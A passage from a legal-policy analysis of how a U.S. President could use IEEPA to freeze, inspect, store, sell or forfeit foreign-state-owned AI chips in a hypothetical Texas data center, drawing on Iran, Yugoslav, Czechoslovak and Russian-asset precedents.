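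In its tariff decision, the Supreme Court did not decide how closely judges may examine the emergency, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *My New Dispatch Article on the Tariff Decision, its Implications* (2026) notes. The government had argued that courts may not review the declaration at all.

### A new emergency or an existing one

A President could issue the freeze under an emergency already in force instead of declaring a new one. IEEPA supports several technology programs besides ordinary sanctions, including what the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, lists as controls on outbound investment, data security and communications technology. Whether the emergency behind one of these programs would cover the freeze depends on how the President described the threat.

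| Emergency | Declared threat | Fit with a freeze on foreign-owned chips |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 13694 (2015) | Serious cyberattacks from abroad | Good if the owner or customer is behind such attacks, otherwise poor |
| Executive Order 13873 (2019) | Technology and services that foreign adversaries' companies supply for use in the United States | Good if the data center sells computing to Americans, doubtful if it works only for its owner |
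| Executive Order 14105 (2023) | Rival countries' progress in sensitive technologies, including AI | Close on the threat, though the program restricts American investment abroad |
| A new declaration | Whatever the President finds | As good as the drafting |

The Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency* (2025) shows that the 2019 emergency was still in use six years later. That emergency concerns suppliers, so it suits AI hardware less well than it first appears to. Its typical case is a Chinese company's equipment in an American network, whereas the example data center may well contain American-designed chips that a foreign state partly owns. The government would have to argue that the company itself supplies technology services. This works if the company rents out its chips, but not if it only trains models for the sovereign fund.

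In January 2021, President Trump used the cyber emergency to issue Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. Such rules would help officials find out who is using a cluster, but would not freeze it. The emergency also concerns cyberattacks, which have nothing to do with a customer training an ordinary commercial model.

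Relying on an existing emergency saves a day or two of drafting and attracts less attention, but it lets the hardware's owner argue that the government is using the powers for a purpose the President never declared. A new declaration requires only a signature and a report, so it is the better choice unless the facts closely match an existing one.

### Naming owners or naming a class of chips

The order also has to identify what it freezes, usually by naming people and companies. Banks and landlords know how to comply with such orders, and the government can tailor its evidence to each owner. But an order that named only the sovereign fund, which owns 45% of the example company, would leave the company's chips running.

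A class order could instead cover all AI chips above a stated performance level in which a particular foreign government has an interest. The words "any property" are broad enough for this. Executive Order 13873 is fairly close to a class order, since it describes a category of technology and a category of foreign supplier without naming companies. A class order would be harder to evade by creating a new company, because the freeze would apply to the hardware rather than to named companies.

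Without an ownership threshold, the order could freeze far too much. One share held by a state pension fund could stop an entire cluster. A 25% threshold would cover the example company because of the sovereign fund's stake alone, and would exclude most passive shareholders. The drafters would have to deal with loans separately, because the foreign bank owns no shares.

Operators would also need to know which chips are covered. A performance threshold needs regular updating as chips improve, and a data center may hold several generations of chips. For a single facility, naming the owners, the company and the site is simpler. A class order makes more sense if a foreign state has stakes in dozens of clusters, and naming the state and setting a minimum stake makes such an order safer.

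### The exemption for information

IEEPA does not let the President restrict the import or export of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. This protection comes from amendments in 1988 and 1994, which list examples ranging from films and photographs to compact disks and news feeds. A separate exemption protects personal communications that do not transfer "anything of value".

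In August 2020, President Trump used the 2019 technology emergency against two Chinese-owned apps, the video platform TikTok and the messaging service WeChat. The Commerce Department then banned business dealings that the apps needed to work in the United States. Three courts issued preliminary injunctions, but Casey and colleagues show that they did so for different reasons:

- In *Marland v. Trump*, brought by TikTok users in Pennsylvania, the court relied on the exemption for informational materials. It compared short videos to films and artworks, and held that a ban on business dealings which made sharing them impossible was at least an indirect regulation.
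- In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump*, brought by the company in Washington, D.C., the court relied on both exemptions. The government argued that messages have value for the platform, but the court replied that this would be true of every telephone company.
- In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, in California, the court relied on the First Amendment, because Chinese-speaking users had no real substitute for the app. The ruling did not depend on the IEEPA exemptions.

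President Biden withdrew the orders in 2021 before any appeals court had decided the issue, so the rulings have limited weight. They still matter for a freeze on AI hardware because in two of them the courts considered the effect on users, not only the commercial dealings.

The exemption does not protect the chips themselves, because the items on the list carry content, while a GPU processes it and keeps nothing in memory once the power is off. An owner might have a stronger argument based on the word "indirectly". If the cluster ran a popular chatbot for users abroad, the owner could compare its answers to TikTok's videos and argue that the freeze stopped a flow of information across the border. The government would reply that the freeze is aimed at the owner's property and that users can switch to another chatbot. The judge in *Marland* accepted that some burdens on information are too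 tangential to count, so the government would probably win, and it would win easily if the chips were only training models.

Unlike hardware, model weights are numbers, learned in training, that the owner can copy as a file. If the sovereign fund asked for a copy of a finished model, it could argue that the file is information and that sending it abroad is a protected export. The argument would be strongest for weights that anyone can already download, since those look most like a publication. It would also apply to ordinary documents and datasets on the servers, which are hard to distinguish from the contents of a compact disk.

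Courts have applied the exemption more narrowly to software. OFAC's rules exclude material that was not "fully created and in existence" at the time of the transaction. In *United States v. Amirnazmi* (2011), a federal appeals court upheld that limit and the conviction of a man who had marketed chemical engineering software to Iranian entities. Under the same rule, neither a half-trained model nor the service of finishing its training would qualify. In *United States v. Alavi* (2008), a trial court in Arizona upheld rules that deny the exemption to software under export controls. The government could therefore remove model weights from the exemption by putting them under export controls before issuing the freeze.

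### An order for the example data center

Suppose the President finds that the sovereign fund's government is using the example data center to develop weapons. The main clauses of the order could be as follows:

1. The President finds that this government's access to large AI clusters in the United States is an unusual and extraordinary threat, declares an emergency, and cites IEEPA and the National Emergencies Act.
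2. All property of the sovereign fund, the second foreign investor and the company is blocked if it is in the United States or an American has it. With the company named, the freeze does not depend on the 50 Percent Rule.
3. Nobody may run, sell, pledge, dismantle or move the 50,000 chips without a license, or give the owner remote access to them.
4. The Treasury, after consulting the State and Commerce Departments, may add anyone who owns or controls the company, acts for it or helps it evade the order.
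5. The landlord and the company must preserve the machines and their records, and tell OFAC who has had access to them.
6. The order does not restrict exports of information that IEEPA protects. Anyone who wants to copy data or weights from the servers must first ask OFAC whether the exemption applies.
7. The Treasury may issue rules and licenses, including licenses to pay the landlord and protect the American pension fund's investment, and must send Congress the required reports.
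8. The order takes effect at once, without notice to the owners.

The sixth clause is the most open to challenge. If a file is exempt, the owner does not need OFAC's permission to export it, and a long wait for an answer could be an indirect restriction. A short deadline for OFAC to reply would make the clause easier to defend.

Blocking orders usually take effect without notice, on the ground that money can move instantly. That reason is weaker for chips, which take longer to move, but much stronger for the data on the servers, because an owner with a day's warning could copy the model weights abroad and erase the records of what the cluster was used for.

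## Keeping, shutting down or removing frozen chips

A freeze makes it illegal to run the chips in the example data center, but they continue their computations until somebody in Texas cuts the power or the network connection. The government relies on the landlord, the company's staff and their suppliers to do that.

The Treasury can send agents to the site, but they may arrive late and do little. On May 30, 1992, President George H. W. Bush froze the property of the Yugoslav government, which had three offices in a building on Third Avenue in New York. Treasury agents inspected the offices on July 9, nearly six weeks later, and left notices on the doors forbidding access without OFAC's permission. They did not change the locks or post a guard, as Judge Lourie (1995) recounted in *767 Third Avenue Associates v. United States*. That may be enough for an office, but six weeks would give the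 owner of AI chips plenty of time to finish training a model over the internet.

Sanctions on hosting companies, which rent out servers, show that a freeze does little if the people running the machines ignore it. In February 2025 the United States, Britain and Australia imposed sanctions on Zservers, a Russian company whose servers ransomware gangs had used. Dutch police seized 127 of its servers in Amsterdam within days, and that seizure, rather than the sanctions, took the machines offline. OFAC listed Aeza Group, another Russian host, that July. Aeza then moved its network addresses to Hypercore, a British front company, which OFAC listed in November. On the same day OFAC listed Media Land, a host based in St. Petersburg, where no American landlord could turn off the power. The example data center is an easier target, because its landlord is American and changing the name of the company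 that runs a cluster doesn't move the hardware.

### Reporting the chips

The initial report is due within 10 business days, and the U.S. Treasury requires it to include supporting documents such as invoices. For a cluster, these would probably include the lease and an inventory of the servers. More than one party may have to file. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010), which OFAC has since amended, mentioned property managers and excused a holder only if it actually knew that someone else had reported the same property. A landlord who isn't sure whether the tenant has filed should therefore file too.

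After that, the holder must report the property once a year. OFAC's *Reminder to File the 2026 Annual Report of Blocked Property* (2026) set a deadline of September 30 for property held on June 30. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the report must include the asset's owner, location, value and type, and that anyone who transfers or unblocks the property must report doing so within 10 business days.

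The penalties for late reports are tiny compared with the value of the hardware. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, a report less than 30 days late can cost $3,642, and one five years late would cost less than $100,000. Willful violations can be crimes, though prosecutions over a missing report alone are rare. OFAC also relies on the holder to report honestly. The reports show where the chips should be, but not whether anybody is using them.

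### Who may still work on the machines

OFAC has no rules written for frozen AI chips, but it reuses much of the same text in each sanctions program. A good guide to what it would write is the Code of Federal Regulations' *Global Magnitsky Sanctions Regulations* (2024), which covers a program against human rights abusers and corrupt officials. Under those rules Americans may not provide services to a blocked person, or services "with respect to property interests" of that person, without a license. They may not receive services from a blocked person either. Applied to the example, where the order blocks the company itself, the rules would probably work like this:

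| Who | Probably allowed without a license | Probably needs a license |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | Guarding and maintaining its own building | Accepting rent, evicting the company, moving the servers |
| Power supplier | Electricity for the building's lights, pumps and fire protection | Electricity to run the servers |
| Technicians | Telling OFAC what is installed and who has had access | Repairing, updating or dismantling the servers |
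| Cloud customers | Moving their work to another provider | Using the servers, or copying their own data off them |

The cloud customers may be the least prepared. An American business that rents some of the chips has done nothing wrong, but it has to stop using them because the service comes from a blocked company. The only copy of its files may be on the blocked company's servers. Any payment it still owes has to go into a blocked account.

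The technicians are not allowed to keep the cluster running, but they might also need permission to shut it down properly, which would take several days of saving data, draining coolant and powering down thousands of servers in the right order. The landlord could cut the electricity instead, but that would risk damaging $2.5 billion of hardware it doesn't own.

OFAC can avoid this by publishing a general license with the order. The license should let technicians shut the cluster down, let customers retrieve their data within perhaps 30 days, and let the landlord keep up security, cooling and fire protection. It should not relax the order's ban on remote access, or the owner could use the shutdown period to finish its work.

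### Who pays the landlord

Under OFAC's standard rule, the "owners or operators" of blocked tangible property must pay for its upkeep and may not use blocked funds to do so. The purpose is to preserve the frozen funds. Judge Gibson (1995), of the U.S. Court of Federal Claims, noted that frozen assets can later be used to compensate Americans with claims against the foreign government.

Under this rule, the example company probably can't pay, because its money is presumably in American banks and the order blocks all of it. Only someone with money elsewhere can pay, and the landlord needs a license even to accept the payment. OFAC has dealt with the licensing problem in two narcotics programs. Its *Narcotics Trafficking Sanctions Regulations and Foreign Narcotics Kingpin Sanctions Regulations* (2021) added general licenses that let blocked traffickers pay for maintaining their property. One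 of these licenses, *Certain transactions for the expenses of maintaining blocked tangible property* in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires unblocked funds from outside the United States.

A similar license for chips would let the sovereign fund pay the rent from abroad. But the fund would be paying $15 million a month to store machines it can't use and might never get back. It might pay for a few months if it expected a settlement, but would probably stop once it no longer expected one.

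The landlord also can't easily collect what it is owed. It can't put the company's deposit toward unpaid rent, because the Code of Federal Regulations treats a setoff against blocked property as a forbidden transfer. An unlicensed court judgment against the servers would be void. Even a license may not cover old debts. In 2012 OFAC penalized a homeowners' association that had a license to sell a blocked condominium, because the association also reimbursed itself for arrears.

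The process took Rockefeller Center almost nine months after its tenant Yugoslav Airlines was blocked in 1992. OFAC soon licensed the airline to enter its premises and pay the rent. The airline didn't pay. A bank had guaranteed $165,586 of the rent in a letter of credit, but the bank was blocked too. In July the landlord asked OFAC for permission to sue, and waited five months for an answer. It got the premises back in February 1993. Gibson held that the government owed it nothing. At the rent in the example, a landlord would lose $135 million over nine months.

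The landlord on Third Avenue also lost. It argued that the government had taken the value of its leases, and that the notices on the doors amounted to a seizure of the offices. Lourie rejected the first argument, reasoning that anyone who leases to a foreign government should know that relations may break down, and that the landlord could still sue its tenants for the rent. He rejected the second because the notices were up for less than three months and the government had let the landlord in the one time it asked.

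A data center landlord would have a somewhat better case. It leased to a Delaware company and may never have heard of the foreign investors. The Yugoslav offices were available again within months, but 50,000 chips would fill the whole building until someone was allowed to move them. The government would reply that the tenant put the servers there, and would cite Lourie's view that a landlord who hasn't asked for permission to use the space can't complain that it was unusable. A landlord would therefore do well to apply early for every license that might help, including one to remove the servers. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Responses to International Conflict and Terrorism* found that courts had rejected all such claims over freezes, though some judges had cautioned against freezes that last too long.

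### Running, powering down or storing the cluster

Once chips are frozen, OFAC can license someone to run them, have them powered down where they are, or have them moved into storage. The choice depends mostly on why they were frozen and how long the freeze is likely to last.

Running the chips makes sense if the government only wants to keep them from a particular foreign state. OFAC could license an American operator to cut off the owner's access and rent the computing time to approved customers. If the chips rent for $2 an hour each and are busy 80% of the time, they would bring in about $700 million a year, almost four times the rent owed to the landlord. That income would go into a blocked account, so the license would have to expressly let the operator use it to pay the landlord and the electricity bill. The Code of Federal Regulations also lets OFAC restrict specific property without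 fully blocking it, which could be a simpler way to limit who uses the cluster.

One drawback of having a new operator run the chips is that the blocked owner may eventually get back a working cluster and an account with more than a billion dollars in it. Another is that the owner's engineers may have left themselves a way in. The new operator would have to copy the storage drives, in case they contain evidence, and then reinstall the software before using the machines. If the government froze the chips to slow down AI development, running them would defeat the purpose regardless of who the customers were.

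Powering down in place is the natural choice for the first few months. It is quick, and the owner or a new operator could restart the cluster within weeks. It also saves the electricity needed to run the full 100 megawatts, which is 876,000 megawatt-hours a year, or about $53 million at an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour. But rent still accumulates, and the landlord can't use the building for anyone else.

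Storage solves the landlord's problem, and over a long freeze it is much cheaper than paying rent. If moving the servers and storing them for two years cost $60 million, which is a guess, that would equal four months of rent. At eight chips per server, there are 6,250 servers to move, and a crew that packed 100 a day would need about nine weeks. The disadvantage is that the cluster would lose its power supply. Little capacity is vacant around Dallas, so finding another 100 megawatts to restart it could take longer than the move.

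A President has already ordered a foreign-owned company to remove its computers from a site. MineOne, which Chinese nationals ultimately controlled, mined cryptocurrency on land it had bought in Cheyenne, Wyoming, within a mile of an Air Force base that operates nuclear missiles. On May 13, 2024, President Biden gave the company 90 days to remove its equipment and 120 days to sell the land. He acted under section 721 of the Defense Production Act, not IEEPA. Section 721 lets the President undo foreign investments that threaten national security.

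The MineOne order is useful mainly as evidence of a realistic timetable for removal. Its 90-day deadline fits the estimate of nine weeks for packing, though mining computers are easier to move than an AI cluster because each one works separately. The order is weaker as a legal precedent because the danger came from the machines' location, so the owner could keep them and run them somewhere else. The danger from frozen AI chips is usually in what they compute, so moving them to another building would not reduce it.

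### Checking that the chips are idle

An inspector can use electricity consumption to tell whether a large cluster is running. With every server unplugged, the building needs power only for things like lighting, security and keeping the air dry. Secretly running 500 chips, or 1% of a 50,000-chip cluster, at 2 kilowatts each would add a megawatt, which would be obvious on a meter. If other tenants share the building, the inspector needs a meter on the frozen company's own circuits.

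Detecting use is much harder if the servers are left on but idle. Idle servers still use considerable power, and normal variation in that power use could mask a small job. This is a good reason to insist on unplugging them. Disconnecting the network cables is also worthwhile, because a cluster without a connection is of little use to an owner abroad, and an inspector can easily see whether somebody has plugged the cables back in.

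A flat meter reading doesn't prove that the chips are still there, because somebody could take out the valuable parts and leave the cases. Inspectors could record the serial numbers at the start, put tamper-evident seals on the servers, and come back to check a random sample. A small team could open 300 of the 6,250 servers in a few days. If 1% of the servers had been emptied or replaced, a random sample of that size would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

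A blocking order does none of this automatically. OFAC would have to write it into the order or the licenses, and would probably need technical help, since it ordinarily works with banks. If the chips run under license, a meter is almost useless because it can't distinguish permitted work from forbidden work, so the inspector would have to rely on the operator's logs of who used the chips and for what.

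### What two years of waiting costs

If the freeze lasts two years and the chips stay in place, powered down, the rent comes to $360 million. Accountants commonly use straight-line depreciation, which spreads the cost of hardware evenly over its useful life. Over five years, the $2.5 billion of hardware loses $500 million a year, or $1 billion during the freeze. Rent and depreciation total $1.36 billion, or almost $1.9 million a day, before interest on the loan.

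The freeze deprives the owner of the income that would have covered the chips' depreciation. It doesn't cause the depreciation itself, because the chips would have lost value even if they had kept running. After two years they have a book value of $1.5 billion, exactly the amount of the foreign bank's loan, which leaves nothing for the shareholders. The American pension fund loses its $450 million, and the sovereign fund loses its investment too.

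The five-year life is the assumption that matters most:

| Useful life | Value lost in two years | Value left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1.67 billion | $0.83 billion |
| 4 years | $1.25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 5 years | $1 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 6 years | $0.83 billion | $1.67 billion |

Large buyers of AI chips have used figures toward the bottom of the table. At the start of 2025, Amazon cut the estimated useful life of some of its servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta adopted an estimate of five and a half years at about the same time, and Alphabet used six. Longer estimates raise these companies' reported profits. The investor Michael Burry argued in late 2025 that two to three years would be more realistic.

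Five years is a reasonable middle figure for depreciating the chips in the accounts, but it may understate the loss on a sale, because a much better generation can suddenly cut the price of older chips. But older chips hold their value well when computing power is scarce. Storing chips prevents wear, but they still become obsolete.

### Who bears the loss in the end

The closest precedent for a long freeze of advanced equipment began in November 1979, when President Carter blocked Iranian property during the hostage crisis. Iran had bought American weapons, and some were in the United States for repair or testing. According to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award* (1988), the equipment in the United States included an F-14 fighter, two helicopters, an air defense system, a submarine and many smaller items.

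The agreement that freed the hostages in January 1981 also required the United States to arrange for the return of Iranian property, subject to American law from before the freeze. That March the United States refused to let the military equipment leave, and Iran took the case to the tribunal the two countries had set up in The Hague. The tribunal held that the United States did not have to return the equipment, because the President had the power to stop arms exports before the freeze.

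The same thing could happen with AI chips, which are also subject to export controls. Even if OFAC lifted the freeze on the example data center, the Commerce Department could refuse to let the owner export the chips. The owner would then have to run or sell them in the United States.

Both sides accepted that Iran should get money, but disagreed about how much. Iran asked for the equipment's replacement value, which it put at $143.3 million plus interest. The United States offered only the current value. It argued that Iran should bear the loss in value because Iran's own conduct had caused the freeze and then the export ban. The United States had proposed selling the equipment in 1982, but Iran had objected, so the United States argued that Iran couldn't claim for the decline since then.

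The amount owed for chips would depend largely on which measure of value applied. The tribunal issued its award nearly nine years after the freeze, by which time chips with a five-year life would have had no book value for almost four years. An owner might claim $2.5 billion in replacement value, while a government paying current value might owe almost nothing. A blocking order or a later settlement should therefore fix a valuation date. The parties should also have the chips appraised in the first weeks of the freeze, while they still have a market price.

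Other Iranian claims took far longer. Wolters Kluwer's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* describes a settlement in the wider military sales case, which also involved a trust account Iran had funded for its purchases. According to Mondaq, the United States paid Iran $400 million in 2016 in partial settlement of a claim, and the largest case was still undecided when the article appeared.

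The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Partial Award* (2020) dealt with claims over civilian property, including some that involved a port, a crating company and a packing company. These firms were in a position much like that of a data center landlord with frozen servers. Mondaq reported that the tribunal ordered the United States to pay about $29 million and return certain items, including a Stradivarius violin, more than 40 years after the original freeze. It was unclear whether the United States had complied.

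The tribunal had read the promise to return Iranian property as covering only tangible property that Iran alone owned. A foreign state negotiating over frozen AI hardware should pay attention to that wording. The sovereign fund in the example owns 45% of the company that owns the chips, so under a settlement with the same terms, the fund's government would have no right to get any of them back.

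## Selling or forfeiting frozen chips in peacetime

A two-year freeze would leave the shareholders in the example data center with nothing, so the government and the company may both want the chips transferred to a new owner well before then. The President can't take title to the chips without a war or an attack. He can try to order a transfer under IEEPA, or have the chips sold and freeze the money. If the owner has broken the law, prosecutors can ask a court to order the chips forfeited.

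### What the Supreme Court allowed with Iran's money

IEEPA lets the President "direct and compel" a "transfer" of foreign property. The scope of those words depends largely on *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court upheld the deal that ended the Iranian hostage crisis.

Dames & Moore, an American company, had agreed to study sites for a nuclear power plant in Iran and said Iran's atomic energy agency still owed it $3.4 million. It sued in December 1979, a month after President Carter froze Iranian property. The Treasury allowed creditors to obtain attachments, which are court orders that hold property to pay a possible judgment, but its rules let it revoke that permission at any time. The company attached property of certain Iranian banks and later won the suit.

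The hostage agreement of January 1981 then committed the United States to move Iran's assets out of American banks by July 19. Carter ordered the banks to send them to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. He also cancelled every interest in the assets that anyone except Iran had acquired since the freeze, which ended the company's attachments. The company sued the government.

The Court upheld both the transfer and the cancellation. The company had argued that a President could only continue a freeze or lift it, because Congress had left the vesting power out of IEEPA. Justice Rehnquist agreed that a President could not take title under the act, but he wrote in a footnote that a President could "otherwise permanently dispose of the assets in the manner done here". Much of the later argument is about the phrase "in the manner done here".

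Iran had agreed to the transfer of its money, which went either back to Iran or into accounts it had accepted, including $1 billion set aside at the Bank of England to pay Americans who won claims against it. American creditors did lose rights against their will, but they had known from the start that the Treasury could revoke those rights. So the Court did not have to decide whether a President could take the assets without Iran's consent.

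Rehnquist also warned that the Court was not laying down general "guidelines" for other situations. The Court heard the case on June 24 and decided it on July 2, to meet the July deadline. It held that IEEPA did not authorize the President to suspend the creditors' lawsuits, because a claim for damages is not a dealing in any particular property. It still upheld the suspension, because Congress had long accepted such settlements by Presidents.

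If the United States settled its dispute with the sovereign fund's government and agreed to send it the 50,000 chips, the President could probably order the landlord to hand them over, and could cancel an attachment that the landlord had obtained after the freeze for unpaid rent. The foreign bank's lien would be harder to cancel because it predates the freeze, and the Court relied on the fact that Dames & Moore had acquired its attachments after the freeze, under a revocable license.

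### The dispute over Russian state assets

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. In a 2022 Lawfare article, Scott Anderson and Chimène Keitner put the American share at $38 billion or more, but a later Lawfare article gave a figure as low as $5 billion.

That April, the Harvard law professor Laurence Tribe and his colleague Jeremy Lewin argued in the *New York Times* that President Biden could already give this money to Ukraine. If they were right, a President could also take a foreign state's AI chips without a war and give them to somebody else.

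Tribe (2022), in *Does American Law Currently Authorize the President to Seize Sovereign Russian Assets?*, relied on the text of IEEPA. He and several co-authors developed the argument in a report for the Renew Democracy Initiative (2023). A standard dictionary from 1977, the year IEEPA was enacted, defined a transfer as a conveyance of "right, title, or interest". On that definition, the President's power to compel a transfer includes the power to compel a change of ownership.

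The report also argued that "transfer" should mean the same thing whether the President prevents a transfer or compels one. Nobody doubts that he can stop Russia from selling a frozen asset to another country, and that sale would transfer title, so the transfers he compels should be able to include title too. Barry Carter, a law professor, had already written in 1987 that the omission of vesting "does not seem significant", because the President could compel transfers anyway.

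The best precedent for this view is from 1992, when President George H. W. Bush used IEEPA to order American banks to send the proceeds of Iraqi oil sales to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Treasury later had the money sent to a United Nations fund for the victims of Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Iraq had refused to cooperate with the fund and, unlike Iran in 1981, had not consented to the transfers. But the UN Security Council had required its members to make them, and Bush cited the statute that lets Presidents carry out the Council's decisions. A President who gave away the chips in the example would have no Security Council decision to rely on.

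Paul Stephan, a law professor at the University of Virginia, thought Tribe was plainly wrong. In *Giving Russian Assets to Ukraine* (2022), he argued that IEEPA allows confiscation only during hostilities or after an attack. Russia had not attacked the United States, so the President could only freeze its assets. Stephan took the same view of private property in *Response to Philip Zelikow* (2022), which matters for the example because a private company owns the chips.

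Andrew Boyle, an international lawyer, added a practical argument in Just Security's *Why Proposals for U.S. to Liquidate and Use Russian Central Bank Assets*. If IEEPA let the government use frozen assets in this way, the government would probably have done so before. Boyle went through the cases that Tribe and Lewin had cited and found a different explanation for each:

- In 2003 the United States was fighting Iraq, so President George W. Bush could vest Iraqi funds under the 2001 power.
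- In 2012 Congress passed a separate law to make Iranian central bank assets available to victims of terrorism.
- With Venezuela's money, and in its plans for Afghanistan's, the government relied on its power to recognize who represents a foreign state. Nobody disputed who represented Russia.

Tribe replied that he had cited these cases only to show that the idea wasn't radical. On the 2001 amendment, he argued that Congress does not repeal a power by implication, and that it often spells out what it has already covered in general terms. The Renew Democracy Initiative's report also argued that a President needs the 2001 power to take property "for the benefit of the United States", but can use the older power to give property to the victims of aggression.

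The critics have the stronger argument. Their main claim is that the power never existed, so they don't need to show a repeal, and the House committee's report on IEEPA supports them. If Tribe is right, a President can't take a foreigner's property for the United States but can give it to anyone else for nothing, and it is hard to see why Congress would have wanted that. The *Learning Resources* tariff ruling also helps the critics, but less directly, because the statute does at least contain the words "compel" and "transfer".

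The case for a compelled transfer is even weaker for chips. The Renew Democracy Initiative's 2023 report concedes that the United States may not take the assets for its own use under the older power, which rules out giving the cluster to a federal agency. Tribe himself suggested in 2022 that the 2001 amendment might have been necessary for land and physical goods, which would include servers, because people hold title to a house or a car in a way they don't hold title to particular dollars. The report does not depend on that distinction, but a lawyer for the chips' owner would certainly quote it.

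Congress settled this question only for Russia. The REPO for Ukrainians Act, passed in April 2024, lets the President "seize, confiscate, transfer, or vest" Russian state assets under American jurisdiction to pay the money into a fund for Ukraine. It also requires him to make financial institutions report any such assets they hold. When the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2024) considered the bill that January, a supporter said its main value was diplomatic, because it could directly make available only a small fraction of the frozen money but might encourage European governments to act on the rest.

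The act is modest evidence for the critics. Congress would hardly have needed it if the President already had the power, and President Biden had not used that supposed power in the two years since the invasion. But a law from 2024 can't show what Congress meant in 1977, and a President may want explicit permission for an action he already believes is legal. The act does show that Congress can authorize peacetime confiscation, one country at a time. An administration that wanted title to a foreign state's AI hardware could ask Congress for a similar law.

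### Selling the chips and freezing the money

A less drastic option is to sell the chips and freeze the proceeds. The section of OFAC's standard rules that makes owners pay for the upkeep of blocked property also lets OFAC have the property sold. The net proceeds go into a blocked, interest-bearing account in the owner's name.

The simplest way to sell frozen chips is for the company to ask for a license. Its managers have good reason to, since a sale would turn a cluster that loses value in storage into money that keeps its value in a blocked account. But a foreign state that hopes to get its computing power back may refuse, as Iran did in 1982 when the United States proposed selling Iran's military equipment. OFAC would then have to order the sale.

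A compelled sale fits IEEPA much better than a gift to a third party. It ends the owner's title to the machines, so a strict critic could still object. But the owner keeps a claim to the machines' value, and the government gains nothing. Stephan told The Dispatch in 2025 that permanent confiscation differs from a temporary measure "meant to prompt compliance". A sale is mostly temporary in this sense, because the government can return the money, though not the chips.

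The buyer should not be a federal agency. If the government ordered the sale, took the machines for itself and kept the payment frozen for years, a court could easily treat the sale as vesting.

#### The Czechoslovak steel mill

The Treasury once did something very similar with industrial equipment. In 1947 Czechoslovakia ordered a steel mill from an American manufacturer, the United Engineering and Foundry Company. After the Communists took power in 1948, the United States refused to let the mill leave the country. The Czechoslovak government still finished paying for it in December 1951, at a total cost of about $17 million including storage. *Czechoslovak Steel Mill and Oatis Case*, an April 1952 memorandum by Assistant Secretary of State Perkins, gives the fullest account of what came next.

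Late in 1951 the Czechs began looking seriously for a buyer. American officials realized that the proceeds would leave the country, and the Treasury blocked the mill on January 17, 1952. A New York firm, World Commerce Corporation, soon proposed to buy it for $10 million and resell it to a West German company. The money would go to a Swiss bank for the Czechs, and in return they would release William Oatis, an American journalist imprisoned in Prague.

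Perkins advised against the deal because it would look like ransom. The mill was also the only sizable Czechoslovak asset in the United States, and Americans whose property Czechoslovakia had nationalized were waiting for compensation. Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed. The government would license a sale only if the proceeds went into a blocked account.

The Treasury ordered the sale of the mill in 1954. Argentina bought it for $9 million, according to *The 1981 U.S.-Czechoslovak Claims Settlement Agreement* (1982). That was just over half of what the Czechs had spent, and $1 million less than the offer two years earlier. Perkins had worried that the mill might become a "white elephant" because World Commerce seemed to be the only serious buyer.

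The money had been in the United States for four years when Congress directed the Treasury in 1958 to hold the net proceeds in a special account. According to the Justice Department's *Completed Programs*, Czechoslovakia had twelve months to reach a settlement, and when it did not, the money went to American claimants. After expenses, $8.5 million was left to share among 2,630 awards worth $113.6 million. *The Gravel Amendment to the Trade Reform Act of 1974* reports that people with awards above $1,000 received only about 5.3%.

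The sale and the taking were separate steps. The executive branch sold the mill and froze the proceeds, and only an act of Congress allowed Americans to spend them. The chairman of the Senate Finance Committee merged the two steps when he recalled, in *Czechoslovakia Claims Settlement* (1974), that "we just took the mill and we sold it".

It is less clear how far the precedent supports a sale under IEEPA. The Treasury acted under a wartime executive order based on section 5(b) of TWEA, which in 1954 still allowed both compelled transfers and vesting in peacetime. The Treasury blocked the proceeds instead of taking them, which suggests that it was using the power to compel transfers. IEEPA kept that power, so if this is what the Treasury did, OFAC could do the same today. But *The Gravel Amendment* described the episode as vesting, and a chip owner would argue that the sale depended on that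 peacetime power, which Congress has since removed.

The United States, Britain and France also held 18.4 tons of Czechoslovak gold that the Nazis had looted and the Allies had recovered. Rather than sell it, the United States refused to agree to its return until Czechoslovakia paid American claimants. That took until 1982, by which time the gold had risen in value from about $20 million in 1946 to about $250 million. Czechoslovakia paid $81.5 million to settle the claims and get the gold back, almost ten times what the mill had raised. *Turning Sanctions into Reparations* (2023) recommended a similar approach to Russia, using sanctions as leverage for a claims settlement.

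Holding out for a settlement worked because gold keeps its value. If the United States had been holding AI chips instead, they would have been useless for bargaining after about five years. A government that wants leverage over a cluster's owner should therefore sell the chips early and bargain with the proceeds.

#### What a sale would leave for the owners

Suppose OFAC has the 50,000 chips sold after one year, when their book value has fallen from $2.5 billion to $2 billion. If it also licenses the company to repay the foreign bank's $1.5 billion loan, $500 million is left. The landlord is owed $180 million in rent for the year. If OFAC licenses that payment too, $320 million goes into the blocked account.

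The date of the sale makes a large difference:

| Sale after | Price at book value | Left after the loan | Left after the loan and unpaid rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $2.375 billion | $875 million | $830 million |
| 6 months | $2.25 billion | $750 million | $660 million |
| 12 months | $2 billion | $500 million | $320 million |
| 18 months | $1.75 billion | $250 million | Nothing, and the landlord is $20 million short |

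Each month of delay costs the shareholders about $57 million, before any interest on the loan. If the chips sold after one year for 15% less than book value, the $320 million would shrink to $20 million. A forced seller often has to accept a discount, but the chips would probably sell better than the steel mill did, since many companies can use them. They would be worth most to a buyer who kept them in place and took over the lease, which comes with 100 megawatts of power.

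The bank could hold up the sale, because few buyers would pay full price for chips that a lender can still claim. The bank therefore has to release its lien, and it will want to be repaid first. If the order blocks the bank as well, the $1.5 billion can go into a blocked account in the bank's name. If OFAC refuses to let the company repay the bank at all, OFAC would have to cancel the lien by order. *Dames & Moore* gives little support for that, because the lien existed before the freeze.

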